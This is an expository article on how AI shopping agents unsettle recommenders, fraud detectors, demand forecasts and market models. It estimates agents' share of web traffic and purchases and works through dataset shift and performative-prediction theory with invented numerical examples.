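# Models of human behaviour in populations increasingly made of AI agents

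## What behaviour models assume about the people they model

A behaviour model is a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to records of what people did and used to predict or rank what they will do next. Firms use these models to choose which products and songs a site displays, hold back suspicious payments, set stock levels, price advertisements and trade securities. AI agents complicate all of these uses. An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as browsing or buying, for a person or firm. According to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), the 2026 holiday season was the first in which shoppers had widely available assistants that could look for a deal and complete the purchase.

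An online shoe shop might run three behaviour models, all fitted to several years of visits by people. One ranks products on the results page, one scores each payment for fraud, and one forecasts how many pairs to order. Now a customer tells an assistant such as Meta's Muse to buy running shoes for under $120. The assistant might use a commerce protocol, which lets it check out directly through the shop's server. More often it uses the same pages that a person would see. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's analysis of orders across its network of merchants, reports that 80% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday were placed this way.

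Suppose an AI agent buying one pair of running shoes for a customer opens twelve product pages within a minute, ignores the sponsored banner, pastes an address into the form and pays. The ranking model records twelve clicks, and the short visits suggest that eleven of the shoes didn't interest the customer. The fraud model receives a session with no typing rhythm and hardly any mouse movement, which in older records usually meant a script. The forecasting model counts twelve signs of interest in running shoes, and if the agent also compared prices at four other shops, their forecasts rise too. All three models are working as designed, but each draws conclusions about a person from the agent's behaviour, using a rule that worked when people did the shopping themselves.

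### Bots and AI agents

A bot is any program that acts online automatically, such as a search-engine crawler, a simple script or an AI agent. A script repeats steps that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent uses a language model to interpret the page and pick the next step. Xu and Li (2026) use this distinction in *Proof-of-Agentness*, counting a program as an agent in a given interaction if a model's output is used to read the information, select the action or produce the response. They recorded 720 visits across three shopping tasks by twelve people, six kinds of ordinary bot and three kinds of agent. Using 40 features that a web server could observe, four classifiers sorted the visitors with an average accuracy of 95.8% on tasks held out of training. The difference can therefore be detected in principle, but with twelve people and bots that the researchers set up themselves,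 the figure is a poor guide to how well a shop could sort its real traffic.

Agents also differ from one another. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) watched seven browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Some agents pasted text while others typed it key by key, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) traces such differences partly to design, because agents that work from screenshots move a pointer from one click to the next, while others rely mostly on the keyboard. A shop therefore cannot account for all agents by adding a single "agent" pattern to its records.

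### Four kinds of behaviour model

A recommender takes in a record of which user clicked, watched or bought which item and when, and returns a ranked list for one user at one moment. A click model infers from clicks how relevant an item was. It commonly splits the chance of a click into the chance that the user looked at that position on the page and the chance that the item suited the user, so a click far down the list counts for more than one at the top. Both kinds of model treat a click as a sign of interest. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper from Spotify, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) trace this habit to a twenty-year-old premise that a human receives, interprets and acts on each recommendation. They expect the premise to fail unevenly, because people will readily delegate reordering printer paper but will still choose the evening's film themselves.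 The inference from clicks to interest was loose even for people, since a log records what someone interacted with but not why, as Sun (2026) points out in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*. An agent that reads the page's code can take in the whole list at once, in which case the click model corrects for a difference in attention that did not exist.

Recommenders also assume that users have hidden but learnable preferences that persist between visits and change slowly, as Li, Han and Zhang (2026) explain in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* They tested nine recommendation methods on Moltbook, a discussion site whose members are all AI agents. Listing the most popular forums predicted an agent's next forum better than a standard method that learns a profile of each member. This is only indirect evidence about shopping, because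 a shopping assistant acts on its owner's wishes and may well have a stable profile of them.

A fraud detector estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent from the amount, the device, the delivery address and the shopper's behaviour during the session. *Why Agentic Checkout Moves Retail Fraud Detection Back to the Identity Layer*, from SEON, a vendor of such systems, lists mouse movement, typing cadence, the order in which a shopper fills in the form and the time spent before adding to the cart. Treating a steady, rapid rhythm of actions as a sign of fraud assumes that the rhythm indicates a program and that a program at the checkout indicates a thief. When an agent buys shoes for its owner, the first assumption still holds but the second does not. PayPal now tells sellers to watch for rapid-fire purchases and for bulk orders placed within seconds, but adds that such signals do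 not always indicate fraud.

A forecast predicts a quantity, such as pairs of shoes, cinema tickets or votes, from past sales and from things that tend to move ahead of sales, such as searches, page views or survey answers. It depends on a fairly stable ratio between these early signs and the outcome. Agents disturb that ratio, and the resulting error can go in either direction. HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, found that 83.3% of the agent activity it verified over the 2025 Black Friday and Cyber Monday period was on product and search pages, while a little over 2% was payment and checkout attempts. A forecast that counted those page views as people would probably be too high. But SEON cites a figure from the same season that shoppers who reached US retail sites through AI assistants bought at a rate 31% above that of other visitors. Some of these shoppers were people who clicked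 a link an assistant gave them. If the browsing happens inside the assistant and people reach the shop only once they have decided to buy, a forecast based on page views will be too low.

A market model uses prices, volumes, orders or bids to predict the next price, how far a large order would move it, or what an advertiser should pay for a click. Its builders typically treat trading volume as evidence of willing buyers and sellers, each with a reason to trade. But two trading programs can produce volume by passing the same contract back and forth, without any new investor. Builders also tend to treat decisions as roughly independent, so that individual mistakes cancel out. This assumption is harder to defend when many customers use the same software. Muse alone placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last full week of November 2026.

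### How agents upset a model

AI agents can make the predictions of any of these models inaccurate in four ways, and all four can occur at one shop in the same month.

1. The mix of users changes. Agents open more product pages per purchase than people do, so the shop's forecast rises although no customer wants more shoes.
2. Agents respond to the model's output differently from people. The shop moves a shoe into the sponsored slot, and people buy more of it while agents buy as many as before.
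3. Algorithms react to one another. The shop's pricing program matches a rival's cut, the rival's program cuts again, and the price slides while demand stands still.
4. Engineers refit the model to data that agents produced. The shop updates its ranking on December's clicks, and in January people see an order that partly reflects what agents opened.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, a 2026 study of source preferences in language models, had models choose among sellers on Amazon. The models put most weight on rating and price, though this varied considerably between models. Amazon's Buy Box algorithm, which picks the default seller, heavily favoured goods that Amazon sells or ships, so its picks seldom matched theirs. A ranking tuned to what people accept by default could therefore poorly predict what an agent will choose.

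The four problems need different fixes. If a shop can recognise agents, it can correct for a changed mix by counting their visits separately. If agents respond differently from people, it needs a second model fitted to agents. When algorithms react to one another, the cause is in a rival's software and may not appear in the shop's own records. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, class this among "destabilising dynamics", in which systems that adapt to each other produce feedback loops. Refitting creates a different difficulty because it contaminates the data that engineers would use to find the fault.

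Some of these problems predate AI agents. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that training on a large static dataset ignores how the deployed system changes its surroundings. A recommender that represents each viewer's tastes as a fixed list of numbers leaves out the effect of its own recommendations on those tastes. Researchers call a prediction reflexive when it changes the behaviour it predicts. AI agents add a second population to the existing feedback loop between systems and their users.

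### Distribution shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that engineers fitted a model to and the data it receives in use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) formally defines this as "dataset shift". Let x be the features that the model observes and y what it predicts, here whether a payment is fraudulent. Shift occurs when the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between fitting and use. Since P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x), this can happen because P(x) changes, so that some kinds of session become more common, or because P(y | x) changes, so that the same kind of session now implies a different probability of fraud. A change in P(y | x) is called concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve that term for cases in which P(x) stays the same, but others whom they cite use it whenever P(y | x)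 changes, and this looser sense suits agents better.

Even a small number of agents can change both how common a behaviour is and what it indicates, and agents usually change both at once. Suppose one in a thousand of a shop's existing sessions is very fast and has no mouse movement, and nearly all of these are fraudulent scripts. Suppose also that half of the sessions run by customers' agents look the same. If agents reach 2% of sessions, their fast sessions make up 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 of all sessions, and everyone else's make up 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001, so agents account for about 91% of the fast sessions. Most sessions that fit the old fraud pattern now come from customers, although neither the thieves nor the human shoppers have changed their behaviour. These numbers are invented, but the change has begun. Forter's *Agentic Commerce Is Here. Can You Spot the Fraud?* attributes 10% of the bot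 traffic in its holiday data to legitimate customers and describes most of the rest as malicious.

In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues called shifts in both parts at once "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". That is true if the changes are unrestricted and nobody learns the outcomes. But a shop eventually learns from chargebacks and complaints which agent orders were fraudulent, and it can use that information to refit its model.

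### Error in a mixed population

Let α be the agent share, the fraction of the modelled activity that agents produce. For a given model,

average error = (1 − α) × (error on people) + α × (error on agents).

The identity follows from the definition of average error. Moreno-Torres and colleagues write a classifier's probability of misclassification as its loss averaged over P(x, y). If that distribution mixes a human part with weight 1 − α and an agent part with weight α, the average loss is (1 − α) times the average loss on the human part plus α times the average loss on the agent part.

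A fraud detector might misjudge 1% of people's orders and 40% of the orders AI agents place for their owners. If agents place 2% of all orders, the average error rate is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0178, or about 1.8%. A manager who watches only the average would see it rise from 1%, when only people placed orders, to 1.8%. The average would not show that agents' orders account for about 45% of the mistakes.

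The unit of α must match the unit of the error, and the choice of unit matters a great deal because agents look at many pages for each payment they attempt. Agents' share of payments by value is still tiny. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports $20 million in agent orders at the payment company Stripe over the 2026 Black Friday weekend, against $40 billion in all payments a year earlier, or about one dollar in two thousand. At that share, misjudging every agent payment would raise a model's value-weighted average error by at most 0.05 percentage points.

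The identity also applies only to errors that can be averaged over individual cases. It does not hold for AUC, a common score for fraud and click models, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC compares pairs of cases, and in a mixed population some pairs consist of one person and one agent. A fraud detector might rank cases correctly within each group and still rate honest agents as more suspicious than human thieves.

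The error on people and the error on agents may both change as α grows. If the shop refits its ranking to agents' clicks, the error on people may rise too, even for customers who have never used an agent. Multiplying today's error on agents by their future share would miss this increase.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Counts of traffic and orders estimate α, but they don't measure how badly a model performs, and they depend on someone recognising the agents. Many of these counts come from companies that sell detection, each of which sees only its own clients' data. HUMAN Security cautions that its figures cover the interactions it verified, not all agent activity.

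Theorists derive consequences from stated assumptions. For example, they can work out whether a model that engineers repeatedly refit will settle or keep drifting. They can establish that an outcome is possible, and under what conditions, but finding the size of the effect in a real shop requires measurement.

Experiments supply some of those quantities. A researcher can put people and agents in the same task, vary α, hold everything else constant and attribute any difference in the results to the agents. Simulations do the same more cheaply by replacing some or all of the people with programs, so the quality of their results depends on how well the programs imitate people.

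Records of deployed systems involve real customers and real money, which no laboratory can provide. But several things usually change at once, so causes are hard to separate. Another limit is that the longest records, from trading, pricing and advertising, cover older automation without language models. These records are relevant to AI agents when any program could produce the effect, as when two algorithms respond to each other's prices. They are weak evidence about effects that depend on how an agent reads a page or weighs an offer, which need to be tested on current agents.

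## How much online activity comes from AI agents

Bots make between a third and well over half of web requests, depending on which requests are counted. AI agents working for customers make up a far smaller share. In the most direct count so far, they were about one in 500 visitors in November 2026 and an even smaller share of orders. Headlines about machines overtaking people online cover bots of every kind, so they are a poor guide to α, the share of agents in the population being modelled.

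### From all bots to AI agents

The best-known figure comes from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites. Bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in its June 2026 data, according to Fortune (2026), and 57.4% in the seven days to June 5, according to PPC Land (2026). These totals include search-engine crawlers, price scrapers and attackers as well as AI agents, because Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as "any non-human Internet traffic". Ticong's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise* (2026) reports that Thales, a French security group, found bots generated 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025.

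Cloudflare's earlier numbers put bots ahead of people well before June 2026, when it said the crossover happened. Its review of 2025 counted requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and layout (Cloudflare, 2025). At the start of that year, bots unconnected with AI made half of these requests and people made about 43%. Bots of all kinds therefore made about 57%, almost exactly the June 2026 figure. By December 2, 2025, people's share had risen to 47%.

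AI companies' bots are a small part of that total. On Cloudflare's network they averaged 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025, ranging from 2.4% in April to 6.4% in June. The data company 51Degrees put them at 13% of web sessions for the year to May 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to The Media Leader's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*. Amazon's bot accounted for 4.1% of sessions and Meta's for 2.9%. These bots mostly gather pages for AI products, and few of them act on behalf of a shopper.

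HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI traffic into crawlers that collect training data, scrapers that fetch current information for AI products, and agents that navigate pages, fill in forms and make purchases. Agents made up 1.7% of AI traffic in December 2025. Over the whole year, crawlers made up 67.5% and scrapers 31.9%, which leaves about 0.6% for agents. The company also found that agent traffic grew 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its 2024 level, but warns that the 2024 base was very low. Its chief executive told MediaPost in *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) that "about 2%" of observed online traffic was agentic. AI traffic is only part of all traffic, so this figure conflicts with the 1.7% unless he was using a different measure.

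These 2025 figures predate Meta's Muse and the other consumer assistants of late 2026. The most useful count for those assistants is *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026), by Jason Packer, who runs a detection service called Telltale Bot. Packer analysed 9.8 million visitors over the 30 days to November 28, 2026. He classed 0.2% as AI agents, meaning assistants that operate a real browser for someone, and 44% as other bots. Excluding the other bots, agents were 0.35% of visitors, or about one in 300.

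Packer's service has only a few dozen customers, so he checked his result against data from Clarity, Microsoft's analytics service. Clarity had studied 5.2 million agent sessions on 230,511 sites, or about 23 per site in roughly a month. If the average site received 50,000 visits in that time, agents made about 0.05% of them; if it received 10,000, they made a little over 0.2%. These figures should be lower than Packer's because Clarity's data ended on September 9 and covered only three companies' agents. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which is updated live and covers more than 5,000 websites, lists 0.1% for browser-operating agents on shopping sites, apparently as a share of those sites' traffic.

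| Source | Period | Unit | Programs included | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, from Cloudflare | June 2026 | Webpage requests | All bots | 57.5% |
| Packer | 30 days to November 28, 2026 | Visitors whose browser runs scripts | Bots other than AI agents | 44% |
| Known Agents | Live index, late 2026 | Page views | All bots it can identify | 34% |
| The Media Leader, from 51Degrees | Year to May 2026 | Sessions | AI companies' bots | 13% |
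| Cloudflare | 2025 | HTML requests | AI bots except Google's crawler | 4.2% |
| Packer | 30 days to November 28, 2026 | Visitors whose browser runs scripts | AI agents | 0.2% |

### Why the counts disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they count different kinds of file. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's public data and reports that bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, far below their share of requests for webpages alone. Counting every file raises the human share because a person's browser also requests a page's images, fonts and scripts, whereas a crawler often takes only the page. Packer's service detects only visitors whose software runs JavaScript, the code that makes a page interactive, so it misses the simplest crawlers. Behaviour models differ in the same way, since a forecast based on server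 logs includes those crawlers and a recommender trained on clicks recorded by a browser script does not.

The same behaviour can look much more common when counted by session than by request. Clarity found that 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout, while HUMAN Security found that 2.3% of agent traffic was on checkout pages. According to Known Agents, the average agent session covers 15.1 pages. If a quarter of sessions each open one checkout page, checkout pages make up 0.25 / 15.1, or about 1.7%, of the pages that agents load, which is close to HUMAN Security's figure.

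Publishers also disagree about what an agent is. DataDome's *Businesses struggle to identify AI agent traffic* (2026) reports nearly 8 billion "AI agent" requests in early 2026, but the company also uses the term for crawling and indexing. Known Agents applies the word to every bot it can name, and the busiest on its list is Microsoft's search crawler. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, is harder to classify. HUMAN Security counts it as a scraper, and it alone made up 31.8% of AI traffic in 2025, about fifty times the share from all agents combined. Its visits could reasonably count as an agent's, since they respond to a person's request. Whether this matters to a shop depends on the shop's data, because a program that fetches a page without running its scripts produces no click data.

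Google's crawler raises a similar problem, since Google uses it for both search and AI training. Cloudflare found that it made 4.5% of HTML requests in 2025, and counting it as an AI bot would have more than doubled the AI share. 51Degrees left Google's crawler out but included Microsoft's.

Most crawlers identify themselves in the user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request, but any program can send any name. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from somewhere else. Programs can also pass for ordinary browsers. TechnologyChecker reports that in Cloudflare's data for June 2026, the browser was given as Chrome in 78.6% of bot requests and 68.3% of human requests. Counts based on declared names miss programs that pose as browsers. Inferring identity from behaviour can catch some of these programs,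 but any detection errors carry over into the count.

Measurements of AI traffic vary widely between companies. OpenAI's bots made about 69% of the AI traffic that HUMAN Security observed in 2025, but less than 1% of the AI bot sessions in 51Degrees' data (0.09% of all sessions). Different units and customers may explain some of this nearly hundredfold gap, but it is too large for either figure to be trusted as a picture of the whole web. Akamai (2025), another large network company, put AI bots at nearly 1% of all bot traffic, while Known Agents puts them at 29%. Known Agents counts only bots it can identify, which probably excludes many anonymous scripts from the total and so raises the AI share.

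The measured share of bots also depends on which traffic is counted. In June 2026 bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore, where many data centres operate, and 11.8% of those from Mexico. Packer notes that site owners who suspect a bot problem are the most likely to sign up with Cloudflare or with him, which probably raises both their figures.

Nearly all the sources named here sell bot detection, blocking or both, so they have a commercial reason to stress growth and raise alarm. 51Degrees released its count while launching a product to keep AI bots away from publishers' sites. Packer has a similar incentive, and his 44% figure for bots deserves the same caution. But he also sells agent detection, and his finding that agents made up one visitor in 500 does little to promote it, which makes that figure somewhat easier to believe.

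### Human page views that came from bots

All these counts depend on a classifier, so improving the classifier can change past counts. Around May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, noticed unusually high traffic that its systems had labelled human, most of it from Brazil. It updated its bot detection and reclassified its traffic from March to August. Much of the extra traffic in May and June turned out to come from bots built to evade detection. Marshall Miller of the Foundation published the revised figures that October in the post *New User Trends on Wikipedia*. They showed human page views roughly 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

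Anyone using the original series to forecast interest in a subject would have seen a surge of readers while readership was shrinking. The Foundation could correct the series because it still held records it could reclassify, but a firm that keeps only monthly totals could not make the same correction. The episode shows that a filter can label a large volume of automated reading as human for months, though it does not show that the bots were AI agents. An agent operating an ordinary browser is harder to recognise than a crude scraper.

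Cloudflare's series has similar breaks. On September 24, 2026, the bot share of all requests jumped by about two points, and it stayed near 39.6% for the rest of the month. The jump appeared on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker attributes it to a change in what Cloudflare classes as automated. In June 2026, Anthropic's share of requests from verified bots rose from below 2.5% to 12.7%, probably because Cloudflare had begun to verify one of its programs. A model trained on data spanning either date would treat a change of labels as a change in behaviour.

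Even correctly labelled bots can distort statistics about people if nobody removes them from the data. Across all of Cloudflare's traffic, the share of requests from desktop computers rose from 54.3% to 60.4% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Among requests classed as human, it rose only from 43.5% to 45.6%. About two thirds of the overall increase came from bots, which mostly identify themselves as desktop computers. A retailer that designed its pages around the combined figure would be responding largely to bots.

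### From requests to purchases

Suppose 100 people each buy one item from a shop, and five of them use an AI agent to do it. Each agent loads 200 pages while comparing products, and each of the other 95 people loads 10. The agents load 5 × 200 = 1,000 pages and the people load 95 × 10 = 950, so agents account for 51% of page views but 5% of purchases. A ranking model trained on page views would give the five agents' activity more weight than the other 95 customers' browsing, while the agents would have little effect on a model trained on purchases.

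In general, let s be the share of shoppers who delegate and r the number of pages an agent loads for each page a person loads. Then

agents' share of requests = s × r / (s × r + 1 − s).

With s = 0.05 and r = 20, this again gives 51%. But 200 pages is a high assumption that makes the effect larger. If agents load 15 pages, close to the average that Known Agents reports, r is 1.5 and the same five delegating customers produce about 7% of requests. That average has more than doubled in 90 days, so r is changing too.

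The example also assumes that every agent completes its purchase. If four of the five report their findings to their owners, who then buy the product themselves, agents make only 1% of purchases while their share of requests barely changes. Current agents mostly browse. In HUMAN Security's data for October 2026, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages, up from 77% in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). When the owner makes the purchase, the shop records it as a human choice even though an agent drew up the shortlist.

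Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reports that agents placed about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or 0.016%. In Packer's count, which excludes bots, agents' share of visitors was about twenty times as large. The two figures come from different sets of sites, but the gap is consistent with agents browsing far more often than they buy.

The Stripe figures imply a somewhat larger share by value, about one dollar in two thousand. Stripe may see more agent orders than most companies because its digital wallet connects AI assistants to customers' bank accounts, but it may also miss agents that type a saved card number into an ordinary form. Landymore reports that Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said the people who use it seem to come back.

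Figures for "AI-driven" sales are much larger. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) gives Salesforce's forecast of $75.8 billion for Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday. That sum must cover far more than what agents bought. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91% in a year, but this doesn't show what share of all traffic came from AI.

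Survey answers also suggest that consumers buy through AI agents far more often than they actually do. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites a finding that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers began their Cyber Week shopping with AI. Trusting an agent in principle is different from giving it a card number, which few people had been able to do for long. Still, using 23% as an estimate of agents' share of purchases would have overstated that share by a factor of more than a thousand.

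### Which models already face a large agent share

A "most viewed" list or a demand forecast built on unfiltered server logs may already get a third to a half of its data from bots, and more on some sites. Little of that comes from AI agents acting for customers. Most of it can be removed by identifying crawlers and leaving them out, as search engines and publishers have long done.

Recommenders and click models usually learn from events that a script records in the browser. On Packer's sites, agents were about one in 300 visitors after he removed the bots. If agents click as often as people do, they can hardly change the ranking of a popular product. But a handful of agents opening every option could change the ranking of an item that only a few dozen people view in a month.

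Based on the holiday figures, α is at most about one in two thousand for models of purchases, including stock forecasts based on sales. Fraud detectors score the same orders, so agents can't yet lower the detectors' average accuracy by much, even if honest agents make up many of the fast sessions that look suspicious.

Averages also hide how unevenly agent traffic is spread across types of site. In 2025 retail received 46.6% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security saw, streaming and media 28.5%, and travel 19.2%. Travel received 38.4% of the traffic from agents not built into a browser. An airline that forecasts demand from fare searches is therefore likely to face a substantial agent share sooner than a bank or a local newspaper. On the all-agent site Moltbook, α is 1 by design. These counts exclude stock exchanges and advertising auctions, where older kinds of program have traded and bid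 for years.

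## Theory of predictions that change behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy need not hold under another. People decide how much to spend, save or hire partly by watching what the government does, so a new policy changes their decisions and so changes the relationship. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The usual example is the Phillips curve, which shows that unemployment has historically tended to be low when inflation is high. A central bank might accept more inflation, hoping to create jobs. But firms would come to expect the higher inflation and adjust their hiring, and the extra jobs could disappear.

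Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the American gold store, so a model fitted to its records would find no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies. A manager who trusted the model would dismiss the guards, even though they keep thieves away. A fraud team makes the same mistake if it switches off a rule because the rule no longer catches anyone.

Lucas's remedy was to model the causes of the relationship, such as people's preferences and resource limits, because a policy change does not alter them. With AI agents, a shop's old estimates can fail even if its rules stay the same, because the customers responding to those rules have changed from people to software.

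### Forecasts that come true after publication

Economists worried about self-defeating forecasts long before Lucas. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can change behaviour and still be correct.

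A published forecast ŷ leads to an outcome R(ŷ), with both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, its graph runs from the left side of a square to the right side without a break, so it must touch the diagonal, where R(ŷ) = ŷ. A forecaster who publishes the value of ŷ at that point will be right. This proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. In practice, firms look for it by repeatedly refitting their models.

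### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first appeared in 2020) extended this reasoning to machine learning. Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers set during fitting, and let z be one case, such as a customer's features and what the customer did. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts case z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replaced this distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases after the firm starts using model θ.

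Two kinds of model then become worth looking for:

- A stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that it produces itself, D(θ). If the firm refits to those data, it gets the same model back.
- An optimal model has the lowest average loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

The two can differ, as a small example in the paper shows, given here with invented numbers. A coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 72.2% matches the resulting chance of heads, so it is stable. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75%, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

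A recommender can predict its users better by finding out what they like or by pushing them towards things that are easy to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. Firms that simply refit to new data are searching for a stable model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a firm can check stability using only the data its current model produced. To check optimality, it would have to know how every other model would have affected its customers.

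### When retraining settles

Whether repeated refitting reaches a stable model depends on three quantities in Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem.

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most ε × d. The distance between two sets of data here is the "earth mover's distance", the least effort that would reshape one distribution into the other, counting the amount of probability moved times how far it travels.
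- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point changes.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum. A large γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Changing the model by d moves the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the best-fitting model then shifts by at most (εβ/γ) × d. Each refit therefore multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1, so the distance shrinks toward zero.

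The error shrinks more slowly as εβ/γ approaches 1, which matters to a firm that refits once a month. Cutting the initial error a hundredfold takes 7 refits when εβ/γ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9 and about 460 when it is 0.99. This ratio also affects error margins. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time did so less often as the feedback grew stronger.

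The theorem needs all of its conditions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. The forecaster publishes 0, observes 1, publishes 1, observes 0, and so on forever. No stable forecast exists because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at one half, where the forecast and the outcome would otherwise have met.

### People and agents together

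The extension to a mixed population is an original derivation from the definition of sensitivity, and not a published theorem. Suppose agents produce a share α of the activity. Let D_H(θ) be the data that people produce under model θ and D_A(θ) the data that agents produce, with sensitivities ε_H and ε_A. The firm receives the mixture

D(θ) = (1 − α) D_H(θ) + α D_A(θ).

When the firm changes its model, one way to reshape the old mixture into the new one is to move the human part onto the new human part and the agent part onto the new agent part. A cheaper way may exist, but the cost of this one sets an upper limit on the distance. Hence

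ε ≤ (1 − α) ε_H + α ε_A.

Retraining converges if the right-hand side is below γ/β. When agents alone are too sensitive for convergence but people alone are not, this condition holds for every α below (γ/β − ε_H) / (ε_A − ε_H). Similarly, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, when several organisations learn together, stable points depend on the average sensitivity across the groups whose data each organisation sees.

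Suppose a museum publishes a forecast θ of how many visitors will arrive at noon. Some people stay away after reading it, and agents that plan days out read it too. In this invented example, arrivals are 100 + sθ, where s is −0.2 if people do all the planning and −1.6 if agents do. A forecast of 50 leads to 90 arrivals if people plan the visits and 20 if agents do. If agents plan a share α of the visits, s is the weighted average of the two values, −0.2 − 1.4α.

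Refitting with squared error here means that each day the museum uses yesterday's arrivals as its new forecast. For squared error, γ/β equals 1, so refitting converges when s is between −1 and 1. This holds when α is below 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57.

| Agent share α | Forecast that comes true | Multiplier, full refit | Multiplier, half step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 62 | −0.62 | 0.19 |
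| 0.5 | 53 | −0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 46 | −1.18 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 38 | −1.60 | −0.30 |

The multiplier is the factor by which each update scales the distance between the current forecast and the forecast that would come true. With α at 0.3, the forecast that would come true is 62, and a first forecast of 50 is followed by 69, 57 and 65, which approach it. With α at 0.7, it is 46, and the same first forecast is followed by 41, 52, 39, 54 and 36, each further from 46 than the last. By the fifteenth refit, the formula gives a negative number of visitors. If the museum rounds that up to zero, its forecast then alternates between 0 and 100, because a forecast of 0 fills the galleries and a forecast of 100 empties them.

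A forecast that would come true exists at every value of α, but refitting can reach it only when α is below 0.57. The swings take longer to die down as α approaches this threshold, which gives some warning. At α = 0.5 the museum needs 44 refits to shrink an error a hundredfold, compared with three when people do all the planning.

The assumed responses determine the direction of the effect. If people reacted strongly to the forecast and agents ignored it, a growing agent share would steady the museum's arrivals. The derivation also assumes that the forecast doesn't alter α and that people respond to it the same way regardless of the number of agents. Either assumption could fail, for example if a forecast of long queues led more people to let an agent book for them.

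### Smaller steps and longer memories

The museum can make its forecasts converge without knowing s by moving only part of the way towards each new estimate. If it moves halfway, the multiplier becomes 1 − ½(1 − s). At α = 0.7 this is −0.09 instead of −1.18. Starting from 50, the next two forecasts are 45.5 and 45.9, and the second is already correct to the nearest tenth. In this example the half step works for every agent share. Convergence is slightly slower when people do all the planning, because the multiplier is then 0.4 instead of −0.2.

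Damping of this kind works because the forecast is self-negating, meaning a higher forecast leads to fewer arrivals. A recommender is often self-fulfilling, since people click on what the site shows prominently. If s were +1.18, each refit would move further in the same direction, and the half step would only slow this, with a multiplier of 1.09. Perdomo and colleagues prove that gradual updates also converge, but their condition is no looser than the one for full refits, because a general theorem has to cover self-fulfilling feedback too.

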